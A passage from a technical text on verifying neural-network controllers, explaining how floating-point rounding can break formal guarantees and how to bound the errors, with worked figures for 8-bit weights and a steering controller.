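If a neural network controls the machine, its rounding errors belong on the list too. A proof about the network usually treats its weights and outputs as real numbers, but the deployed program rounds them. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) searched for and found inputs on which a trained image classifier violates a property that a verifier had confirmed, because the verifier had not accounted properly for floating-point errors. They designed the experiment to provoke this failure,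 but the result shows that rounding can invalidate a formal guarantee.

We account for rounding by replacing the network's output N(x) in the formula with N(x) + r, where r can be any number with absolute value up to a proven bound. The bound must cover the whole calculation, because later layers can enlarge the errors of earlier ones. The bound also depends strongly on the number format. If a program stores weights between −1 and 1 in 8 bits, with 256 evenly spaced levels, each weight can be off by about 0.004. For a neuron with 100 inputs between −1 and 1, these errors can add up to about 0.4.

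The one-neuron steering controller can tolerate some rounding. Its certificate allows errors of up to 0.2 in the velocity of (d, θ), including those caused by errors in the turn rate u. Rounding only the output u to 8 bits changes it by at most 0.004, well within the margin. The certificates of Tuncali and colleagues have a guaranteed margin of only 10⁻⁶. With up to a thousand neurons, even ordinary 32-bit rounding errors might exceed that margin, so the solver's query should include r explicitly.
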